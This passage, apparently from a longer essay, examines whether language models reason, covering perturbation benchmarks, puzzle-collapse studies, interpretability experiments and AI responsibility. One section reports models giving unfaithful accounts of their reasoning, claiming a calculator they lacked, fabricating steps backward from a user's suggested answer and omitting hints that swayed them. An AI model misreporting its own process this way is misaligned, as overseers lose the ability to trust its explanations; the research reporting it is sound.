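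Disputes about reasoning3 depend on what the parties mean by "taking". If Anna agrees with Broome that the right dispositions are enough, she can find out whether the chatbot has them by asking it to check its work. Ben may agree with Boghossian that taking is something further that nobody can define. He and Anna could then agree about the chatbot's every disposition and internal step and still disagree about whether it reasons. Their dispute is substantive if taking is a bedrock concept and verbal if it isn't. Anna can still ask Ben to explain what Luke has that the chatbot lacks, if a child's quick thought about a bicycle counts as reasoning. If Ben answers that Luke is conscious, they are arguing about experience again.

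Fenoglio denies that chatbots reason4, and Anna can agree with him without changing her mind about anything the chatbot does. If they argue, it will be about whether "reasoning" includes having standing among other people, or whether institutions should ever give a machine that standing. Fenoglio says his denial would hold however capable the model was, so it is no reason to expect a wrong answer about the streets. But someone who hears only that the chatbot "doesn't really reason" will probably expect it to get the streets wrong.

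## Denials of reasoning that predict failure

Many people who deny that language models reason expect them to give wrong answers when someone changes a problem, because they think the models only match patterns in their training text. Researchers have tested this prediction, mostly with school arithmetic and puzzles, and found it partly wrong.

### What a failure shows

Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other instructors. The tutor may suspect her of cheating, or realise that he keeps reusing questions and that she has memorised the answers. Applied to language models, they call this the robustness strategy:

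1. If a model has some capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. So people should be less confident that it has the capacity, which no longer best explains its successes.

How much a failure should lower our confidence that a system can reason depends on how often a system that can reason would fail anyway. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model can reason. She expects a model that can reason to fail an altered puzzle one time in ten, and a model that can't to fail it eight times in ten. If the model fails, the probability that it can reason drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 per cent. But if the puzzle's format is so awkward that even a model that can reason would fail seven times in ten, the probability drops only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8), or about 47 per cent.

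Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's competence, its underlying capacity, from its performance, what it does on a given occasion. A nervous student can fail an exam on material she knows. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with perception. A child who can't see the blackboard may still be able to count.

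Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failed test always shows a lack of competence. For example, a model might do badly when asked whether sentences are grammatical, but still give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that a model that can't answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format may still give the right ending a higher probability.

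Millière and Rathkopf also warn against a bias in how people judge a model's successes. People may assume that if a model solves a problem differently from the way humans do, its method can't be general. Both biases can lead people to miss an ability that a machine has.

Deniers can fairly object that if their opponents may blame any failure on the format, no failure will ever count against a model. So that explanation needs testing too. If tokens explain the trouble with "strawberry", a model should do better when someone types the word with a space between each letter.

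Humans also make mistakes that look like pattern matching. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Language models make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on his injured son, saying "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the story said that the mother had died in the crash, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that people and models go wrong in broadly the same way, by jumping from a familiar-looking question to a learned answer. Nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason. That conclusion would be more reasonable if people got most questions wrong this way, so the frequency of such mistakes matters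 more than any single one.

It is also hard to say how new a problem must be to rule out memory. Changing the names in a story may not be enough, so the psychologist Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write forty new stories about false beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do. A sceptic can reply that the stories were still of a familiar type. The sceptic Millière and Buckner describe would say that models interpolate between their training examples but can't reliably extrapolate to problems unlike them. That prediction is clear enough in principle, but companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often can't tell whether a problem is unlike anything in it.

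### Five small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used the robustness strategy on grade-school mathematics. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular test for language models, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They made 50 versions from each template, 5,000 problems in all. Every version of a problem takes the same steps to solve, so someone who understands one version should be able to solve the others.

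They tested 25 models. Scores varied from one set of versions to another, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Some models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, hardly got worse.

Accuracy fell as Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses to a problem, and it fell faster with each addition. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the hour costs $24. Another adds a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10, which reduces the cost to $18.

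Their best-known problems contain a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. All the models did worse on problems of this kind, and the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini fell by more than 65 per cent. Showing the models eight worked versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause generally didn't help, though it helped some of the weaker models a lot.

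Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to replicate steps from their training data. They added that a grade-school student who really understood the mathematics wouldn't be so sensitive to a change of names. This claim about children may be true, and someone could test it in a classroom. If many children also subtracted the small kiwis, the mistake would be weaker evidence that the models lacked something children have.

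They also compared their distinction between reasoning and memorising with Searle's Chinese room. But the man in Searle's room gives perfect answers. He would answer 190 to the kiwi problem, and Searle would still deny that he understood it. So a model's failure on the problem can't support Searle's kind of denial, and a model that solved it wouldn't refute him.

### Testing the models again

The prediction did less well when Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the same models again. They pointed out that the 5,000 problems are not independent, because if a template is hard, all 50 of its versions are likely to be hard. When they allowed each template to have its own level of difficulty, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. That was before any correction for testing 20 models, about one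 of which would pass the usual threshold by chance even if none had changed.

They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range hadn't increased significantly. To measure this, they added the logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. A problem containing 44 and 58 scores 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.4, and one containing 440 and 580 scores 5.4. Once they took these scores into account, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

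A model that works out what to multiply and then multiplies it wrongly is bad at arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues don't count this as a failure of reasoning. People could argue about the word, but the fault is different from copying a familiar solution. Microsoft's phi-2 seems to have had the arithmetic fault, because its drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and a computer did the sums. The smaller gemma-2b did as well on the new versions as on the old when the sample solutions in its instructions began by listing the quantities in the problem. This suggests that it had been mixing up which quantity each number referred to.

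For two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they found was that the models were repeating learned patterns. The original hypothesis may well be right about these two, but it is much less convincing as a claim about language models in general.

The new analysis doesn't show that the other models were unaffected, either. A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and 100 original problems may be too few to detect a small one. 21 of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, which is suggestive, but they all answered the same questions and faced the same larger numbers, so their results aren't independent. Długosz and colleagues also left out newer models and didn't retest the longer problems, the irrelevant clauses or OpenAI's models, so the kiwi result still stands for the models of 2024.

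### Towers, checkers and boats

Several of the same researchers at Apple then studied reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested them on four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules, and used a program to check every move.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. She may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, she must first move all the others to the third peg, then move them back on top of it afterwards. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2^n − 1 moves. That is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

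In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless her own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, and on harder ones the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they had room to write more.

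The models did no better when the researchers gave them the algorithm to carry out. The number of moves a puzzle required also didn't predict where they failed. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong within 50 moves with twelve. It nearly always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but couldn't get three actors and three agents across the river, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. If they are right, the contrast between the two puzzles is better evidence of pattern matching than the collapse itself, because a general method shouldn't depend on how often people have published a puzzle.

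They concluded that the models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain level of complexity.

### Were the puzzles fair?

Lawsen (2025) objected that some of the puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* had no solution. He made the objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. *The Illusion of Thinking* originally included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that size can get at most five pairs across. A model that correctly said the six-pair puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

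Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles in a revised version. They pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that does have a solution. So Lawsen found a real mistake, but it doesn't explain the collapse.

Lawsen also objects that the answers were too long. Thirteen disks need 8,191 moves, which take about 82,000 tokens to write at about ten tokens each, while some of the models could write at most 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen admits that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway. Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks the first wrong move comes at around move 40 of 255. Cutting answers short could explain unfinished lists, but it doesn't explain an illegal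 move partway through one.

When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he could afford only a few trials. He took this to show that they understood the solution. But the program is a standard exercise, and a model could have memorised it. Shojaee and colleagues compare Lawsen's test to letting a student use software in a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands. The comparison is reasonable, but writing out 1,023 moves isn't a very good test of understanding either, because a person who understood the puzzle perfectly could easily slip somewhere.

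### Many small slips

Small slips could explain a good deal of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, however many disks there are. It will then write a perfect solution with this probability:

- five disks: 0.99^31, or about 73 per cent;
- eight disks: 0.99^255, or about 8 per cent;
- ten disks: 0.99^1023, or about 3 in 100,000.

On a graph, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the model is as good at choosing the next move as before. Lawsen rejected explanations of this kind because they assume that models can't recognise and adapt to their own limits. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports such an explanation. In its test, models have to list the opening moves for a ten-disk tower, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised solution won't help. Accuracy falls as the list gets longer, as it did for Shojaee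 and colleagues, and the results fit a formula for small random errors that build up. Such errors would also explain why giving the models the algorithm didn't help, since knowing a rule doesn't prevent slips in applying it.

But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the first mistake would come at about the same point with twelve disks as with ten, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake much earlier with twelve. Randomness in how a model picks its next token can't be the only cause of the slips either. When Shojaee and colleagues removed that randomness from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, it did slightly worse. It failed every eight-disk tower, having solved 18.2 per cent of them before.

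Whether an accumulation of slips counts as a failure to reason depends partly on what "reason" means. If this account is right, it is mostly wrong to say the models can't reason in the sense of working out which move comes next. The denial is correct about the models in these tests if it means that nobody should trust them with a thousand moves in a row.

But she should say whether she means the model alone or a larger system that includes it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system combining language models with several other methods solved the twenty-disk puzzle in more than a million moves without a mistake. The paper also says that models on their own almost surely fail after enough steps.

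### What newer models do

The collapse still occurs, but at higher levels of difficulty in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several models on the same nine puzzles at the same difficulty levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke down between the first and third levels on puzzles with many steps or constraints. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro reached the fifth or sixth level on most puzzles, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did nearly as well. The Tower of Hanoi, which was prominent in the earlier dispute, was among the puzzles on which models got furthest.

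*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tests two newer models, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, on problems built from circuits. At the lowest depth, Sol 5.6 solved all ten problems and Opus 4.8 solved six. Both collapsed at much greater depths. When the models could write and run programs, both solved all ten problems at the lowest depth and collapsed much less at greater depths. Ten problems is a small sample, and the depths tested were too far apart to show where the collapse began.

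Other predictions have done badly. If a model only recognises familiar wording, it should fail when a puzzle is disguised. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro kept up its high performance on a disguised block-stacking problem, and takes this as a strong sign of "genuine topological reasoning". The result is evidence that the model does not depend on the usual vocabulary of blocks and stacks. Calling this reasoning "genuine" is a stronger claim, since a model might recognise the same structure under the disguise without reasoning through the problem.

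Models have also solved problems that didn't exist when their developers trained them. Keller and Eisenmann report that language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students that sets new problems every year. A sceptic can answer that these problems resemble earlier Olympiad problems, so solving them is still interpolation. She may be right, but then interpolation includes writing proofs that most adults couldn't write, and saying that a model "only" interpolates no longer gives much reason to expect it to fail.

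These results can't be combined into one score for the sceptics, because each study used different problems and models. It is false that models fail whenever somebody changes a problem. The prediction that a model without tools will become unreliable as the number of steps grows has held up much better, though the number at which this happens keeps changing. Capable models can still be erratic. Millière and Buckner note that models that solve advanced mathematics problems can fail on variations of the trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

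### Keeping the denial after the prediction fails

Suppose Ben said in 2024 that language models don't reason, and predicted that they would keep subtracting the small kiwis. If Anna shows him a newer model that solves a hundred new problems of this kind, his prediction was wrong. His denial was substantive, and the model's answers partly refute it.

Ben can't count the failures as evidence for his view and dismiss the successes as irrelevant. On Anna's figures, a model that could reason would pass an altered puzzle nine times in ten, and a model that couldn't would pass it twice in ten. Starting from 50 per cent, a failure lowers the probability that the model can reason to about 11 per cent, and a pass raises it to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. Ben can dispute the figures, but if he expected failure more strongly than Anna did, he has to give some weight to success.

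If he still says that the model doesn't reason, Anna should ask him what he is now saying about it. He may have a narrower prediction, for example that the model will fail when a problem has twenty irrelevant clauses. That is a good claim if he makes it in advance. Or he may say that it doesn't count if the model used a calculator or wrote a program, as Shojaee and colleagues say about tools. That limits his claim to what the model does unaided, and he should consider whether he would say the same of a mathematician who needs pencil and paper.

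He may also have had a deeper claim all along. From the start, Mirzadeh and colleagues defined reasoning as a process and treated wrong answers as a sign that the process was missing. Someone who holds this view can still deny that a model reasons when it answers correctly, as a doctor can still suspect an infection in a patient without a fever. But the doctor should be less sure than before, and she should order a blood test. If Ben thinks the model reached 190 without keeping track of Oliver's kiwis, more kiwi problems won't settle the matter, and someone will have to look at what happened inside the model.

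## What happens inside a model when it appears to reason

Researchers can test a claim about what caused an answer more directly in a language model than in a person, because they can record every number the model computes, change some of them and run the model again. They call this kind of research mechanistic interpretability.

### Reading a model and altering it

A model keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. It revises each list in many successive stages of calculation, called layers, and the final list for the latest token determines which token is likely to come next.

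To find out what an activation contains, researchers often train a much smaller program called a probe. They might give it activations from sentences with singular and plural subjects, and let it learn to tell them apart. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b:

score = w · x + b

A positive score means "plural". Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the weights were 2 and −1, and b was −1. The probe would classify the activation (3, 1) as plural, because its score would be 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and (1, 3) as singular, because its score would be 2 − 3 − 1 = −2.

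A successful probe shows that the information is in the model, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of a climate model. An expert could find jet streams in its calculations even if none of its variables stood for a jet stream, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams.

So researchers also have to change the information and see whether the model's behavior changes. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. The test is stronger if researchers predict the particular new answer that a change will produce, because almost any damage to a model can produce a wrong answer.

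### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

A single neuron in a model often has many unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, made up of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. They traced which features affected which others and found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The substitute only approximates the model, so they tested the path in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model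 named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, but a direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the answer. Someone who says the model worked out the capital and someone who says it relied on an association can both be partly right.

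Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from the successes. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can take such steps, but not how often it does.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested larger sets of questions. For each word, they calculated how changes in an activation affect the model's chance of producing that word, at that point or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. They call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the model's answer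 changed from 8 to 6.

They did the same with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the replacement 54 per cent of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so 70 per cent of the time. Replacing the animal typically took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than replacing the number. If the representation of "spider" simply contained a little of the answer "8", both replacements should work at the same depth.

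The 70 per cent isn't the proportion of questions on which the models reason. When a replacement failed, the model may have used a shortcut, or the lens may have missed the intermediate step, because it can only find concepts that correspond to a single token.

Another of their experiments shows why it matters whether a model uses what a probe can read, because most of what could be read had little effect on the answer. They made a representation of each intermediate step by a different method and split it into two parts. The part that the lens could express accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in the representation, but replacing it changed the answer as predicted on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Replacing the rest did so on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when they also prevented the rest from affecting the first part.

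The same information can also matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

In both studies, Anthropic's researchers examined Anthropic's own models. For the second, the company published invited comments from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. These comments are useful, but they aren't the same as other laboratories repeating the experiments.

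### How models add

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku both calculates and remembers when it adds 36 and 59, using two paths that work at the same time. One uses the rough size of the numbers to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits and a memorised table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model combines these results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

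In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues describe something similar in other models as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely. They contrast this with both a proper algorithm and memorising the answers.

The partial rules can be general. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. Nobody had asked the model to add anything, so it seems unlikely that it had only memorised how to answer sums.

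A model can also learn a more unified method. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small model to add on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first the model memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100 per cent.

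The model had learned to treat each number as a turn around a circle. A number a becomes an angle of 360a/113 degrees, so 55 is a turn of about 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of about 226.2. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which ends up in the same place as 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. To combine the turns, the model used formulas from trigonometry, including this one:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

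Here a and b are the two angles. The formula gives nearby numbers, such as 12 and 14, almost as high a score as the correct answer, 13. The model therefore repeated the calculation on several circles turning at different speeds, because only the correct answer scores well on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues disabled this mechanism, and then everything except it, at different points in training. They found that it had formed gradually, before the model's scores jumped, while the memorised answers were still there. A penalty on large weights during training later removed the memorised answers. So a model can go from remembering to calculating without any change in its answers on familiar sums.

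This model only added numbers on a clock, so it doesn't show that a chatbot's methods are equally tidy. But it refutes the general claim that a network trained to predict the next token can only memorise.

### A board that nobody showed the model

Researchers have also looked for internal models of a situation. In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of past moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns which square. Beckmann and Queloz report that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening they had left out of its training. That opening accounted for a quarter of all possible games.

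Li and colleagues found that complicated probes could read the state of each square from the activations, with errors as low as 1.7 per cent, but linear probes could not. A sceptic could reasonably reply that a complicated probe might be computing the board state itself. Nanda and colleagues then used linear probes to label squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and these could read the board almost perfectly. The model had been representing the board relative to the player about to move.

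Both groups also altered the board inside the model, for example by changing the colour of a disc. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Li compares this to a crow that listens to people calling out moves and starts calling out legal ones. If someone finds a copy of the board made of seeds on the crow's perch, rearranges the seeds, and hears the calls change to match, it is hard to say that the crow was only repeating sounds.

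Nanda and colleagues, however, noticed that the model seemed to rely less on its board in the last few moves of a game, when simpler rules may be enough. When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions the probes had found, neighbouring squares appeared next to each other, as on a real board. The method may produce some of this pattern, because Li and colleagues had seen a fainter one of the same kind even with probes trained on random data made from the moves. Othello also has just 64 squares and no hidden information, so a model that can keep track of its board may still lose track of what happens in a hospital ward.

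### Are the written steps the real ones?

A chain of thought may not show how a model reached its answer, though reading one seems easier than examining the model's internals. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers had found a different process inside the model.

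Researchers compared three of a model's written solutions. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and it found the root of 64, as it said it had. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. In the third, a user said that he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written steps changed to lead to the new one.

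Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in only about 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent.

People also give explanations that leave out what influenced their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and when asked whether the position could have mattered, nearly all said no.

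A false explanation therefore doesn't show that no reasoning produced the answer. The model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was false, but it had calculated the sum by another method. Its explanation of the cosine was also false, and in that case it seems not to have calculated anything. Telling these cases apart requires examining the process that produced each answer, since the explanation was false in both.

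The shoppers explained their choice of stockings after making it, but a model writes its chain of thought before it answers and then uses that text to produce the answer. So the text can help the model reach the right answer even if it describes poorly how the model got there.

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people shouldn't call the text a model writes before its answer "thinking." They say it looks like human thought because models learn to imitate text written by people, and that this resemblance gives users unjustified confidence in the answers. Experiments from Kambhampati's group support part of this argument. The group trained small models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search. Some models learned from steps that belonged to the wrong maze, and they did about as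 well as models that learned from the right steps, so the steps must have helped for some reason other than being correct.

That is a substantive finding about those small models, but it may not apply to a large model doing arithmetic. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the intermediate concepts that their lens could find, a model's answers to school mathematics problems got much less worse if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They think the model was storing results in its written steps that it would otherwise have had to hold internally. This is plausible, but writing more also gives a model more computation, whatever it writes. A better test would be to change one written number and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

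If it does, Kambhampati could still object that users trust the word "thinking" too much, but another maze experiment wouldn't help settle that.

### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three levels of understanding. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected.

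At the first level, *conceptual understanding*, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses are all to that bridge. When they set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The feature is therefore not only detectable but also affects what the model writes.

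*State-of-the-world understanding* also requires connections between concepts that reflect the facts, such as the one between the bridge and San Francisco. The Othello model meets a more demanding version of this standard, because it has to update its board after every move. The step from Dallas to Texas seems to fit this definition too.

A model has *principled understanding* if it has found a rule that unifies many facts and no longer needs to remember them one by one. The best example is the small model that learned to add on a clock. Beckmann and Queloz don't count a simpler mechanism that completes repeated names. If "Michael Jordan" has appeared earlier in a text and "Michael" appears again, the mechanism copies the word that followed it last time. It works for any name, but it doesn't connect any facts. They also distinguish applying a rule learned in training from finding a new rule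 for a new kind of problem, and the clock model shows only the first.

This scheme is helpful because it replaces one question about understanding with several that researchers can answer separately. A model can meet the third standard for adding on a clock but fail the first for some obscure bridge. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that a model may use a principle and a crude shortcut side by side. But they chose to define understanding by such connections, so someone who thinks understanding requires experience, as Ben did in the case of the chatbot Z, can accept all their evidence and still reject the definition.

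### How much like a person?

The title of the paper by Gurnee and colleagues refers to global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes run in the brain without our awareness, and that we become aware of something when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of these processes can use. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts their lens finds have a similar role in a model. The model can report them and use them for many purposes, and only a few are active at once. When they gave a model a blend of two country names, the early layers reflected the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through, the activations settled sharply on one country or the other. The theory predicts something like this in brains.

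The resemblance is incomplete. The brain's workspace depends on signals going back and forth between regions, while a language model calculates each token in a single pass through its layers, in one direction. Gurnee and colleagues also found no clearly separate specialised processes, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, comment on the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was in progress, and the report changed partly in response to their questions.

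Whether these differences matter depends on what someone is denying. If back-and-forth signals make a brain conscious, then their absence is a reason to doubt that the model is conscious. Neuroscientists can look for evidence in people about whether consciousness depends on these signals. It is much less obvious why a system would need them to reason, for example to work out the capital of Texas.

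Suppose Anna and Ben agree about everything Lindsey and colleagues found about how a model adds 36 and 59. Ben says the model isn't reasoning, because a person would carry the 1. But plenty of people would add 36 and 60 and subtract 1, and he wouldn't deny that they had reasoned. If any difference from the usual human method were enough, he would also have to deny that Block's friendly Martians reason.

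Ben might have a better objection. If the model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, a poor estimate should sometimes make it wrong by ten. For example, if it estimated the sum at 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. Ben could predict that the model will make this mistake more often as the numbers get longer, and argue that a reasoner would notice it. That is a claim about the model, which Anna can check by giving the model a few thousand sums.

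Ben might instead say that the model doesn't *take* 36 and 59 to support the answer, in Boghossian's sense. Replacing features couldn't settle that unless he explained what taking would change. Or he might say that reasoning has to follow a single method throughout, so a mixture of partial rules doesn't count, however well it works. Anna could ask why he requires a single method, and he might have good reasons, such as that single methods are easier for people to check. But he and Anna already agree about how the model got 95, so they would be arguing about which standard to use.

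## What it takes to be responsible

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented a sea captain who got drunk every night of his last voyage and lost his ship. In *Responsibility*, Deborah Johnson distinguishes four senses of the word "responsible" in Hart's story. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers' safety, meaning that his role included looking after them. He insisted that winter storms were responsible for the loss, meaning that they caused it. The courts held him legally responsible, which made him liable to punishment and damages. Although people said he was insane, his doctors thought he was responsible for his actions, meaning that he could understand and control them.

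*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on Hart's senses of responsibility and applies them to an imaginary fatal collision between a crewless ship steered by AI and a crewed ship. Suppose Anna says the AI pilot was responsible and Ben says it wasn't.

Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. If fog hid the ships from each other, the crewed ship didn't turn and the pilot held its course, those three facts may have been enough for a collision. The first two wouldn't have been enough without the third, so the pilot's holding its course was a cause, as was the fog. The pilot also had a task, to keep clear of other ships, and failed at it. Porter and colleagues don't think it had a duty, because only moral agents and legal persons have duties. They add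 that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so a court might make the owner pay, but not the pilot.

If Anna meant that the pilot helped cause the collision and Ben meant that nobody can sue it, they are both right and can stop arguing. Part of the dispute about Kiro can be settled in the same way. Amazon blamed its outage on misconfigured access controls, and its critics blamed the agent. If the outage happened as the Financial Times reported, both were causes. *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent 2010) distinguishes six concepts of responsibility, traces several common disputes to them and suggests a way to resolve such disputes. Such distinctions are useful only up to a point. John Gardner remarks in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* that the word may have many shades of meaning in idiomatic English, but only some of them are of philosophical interest.

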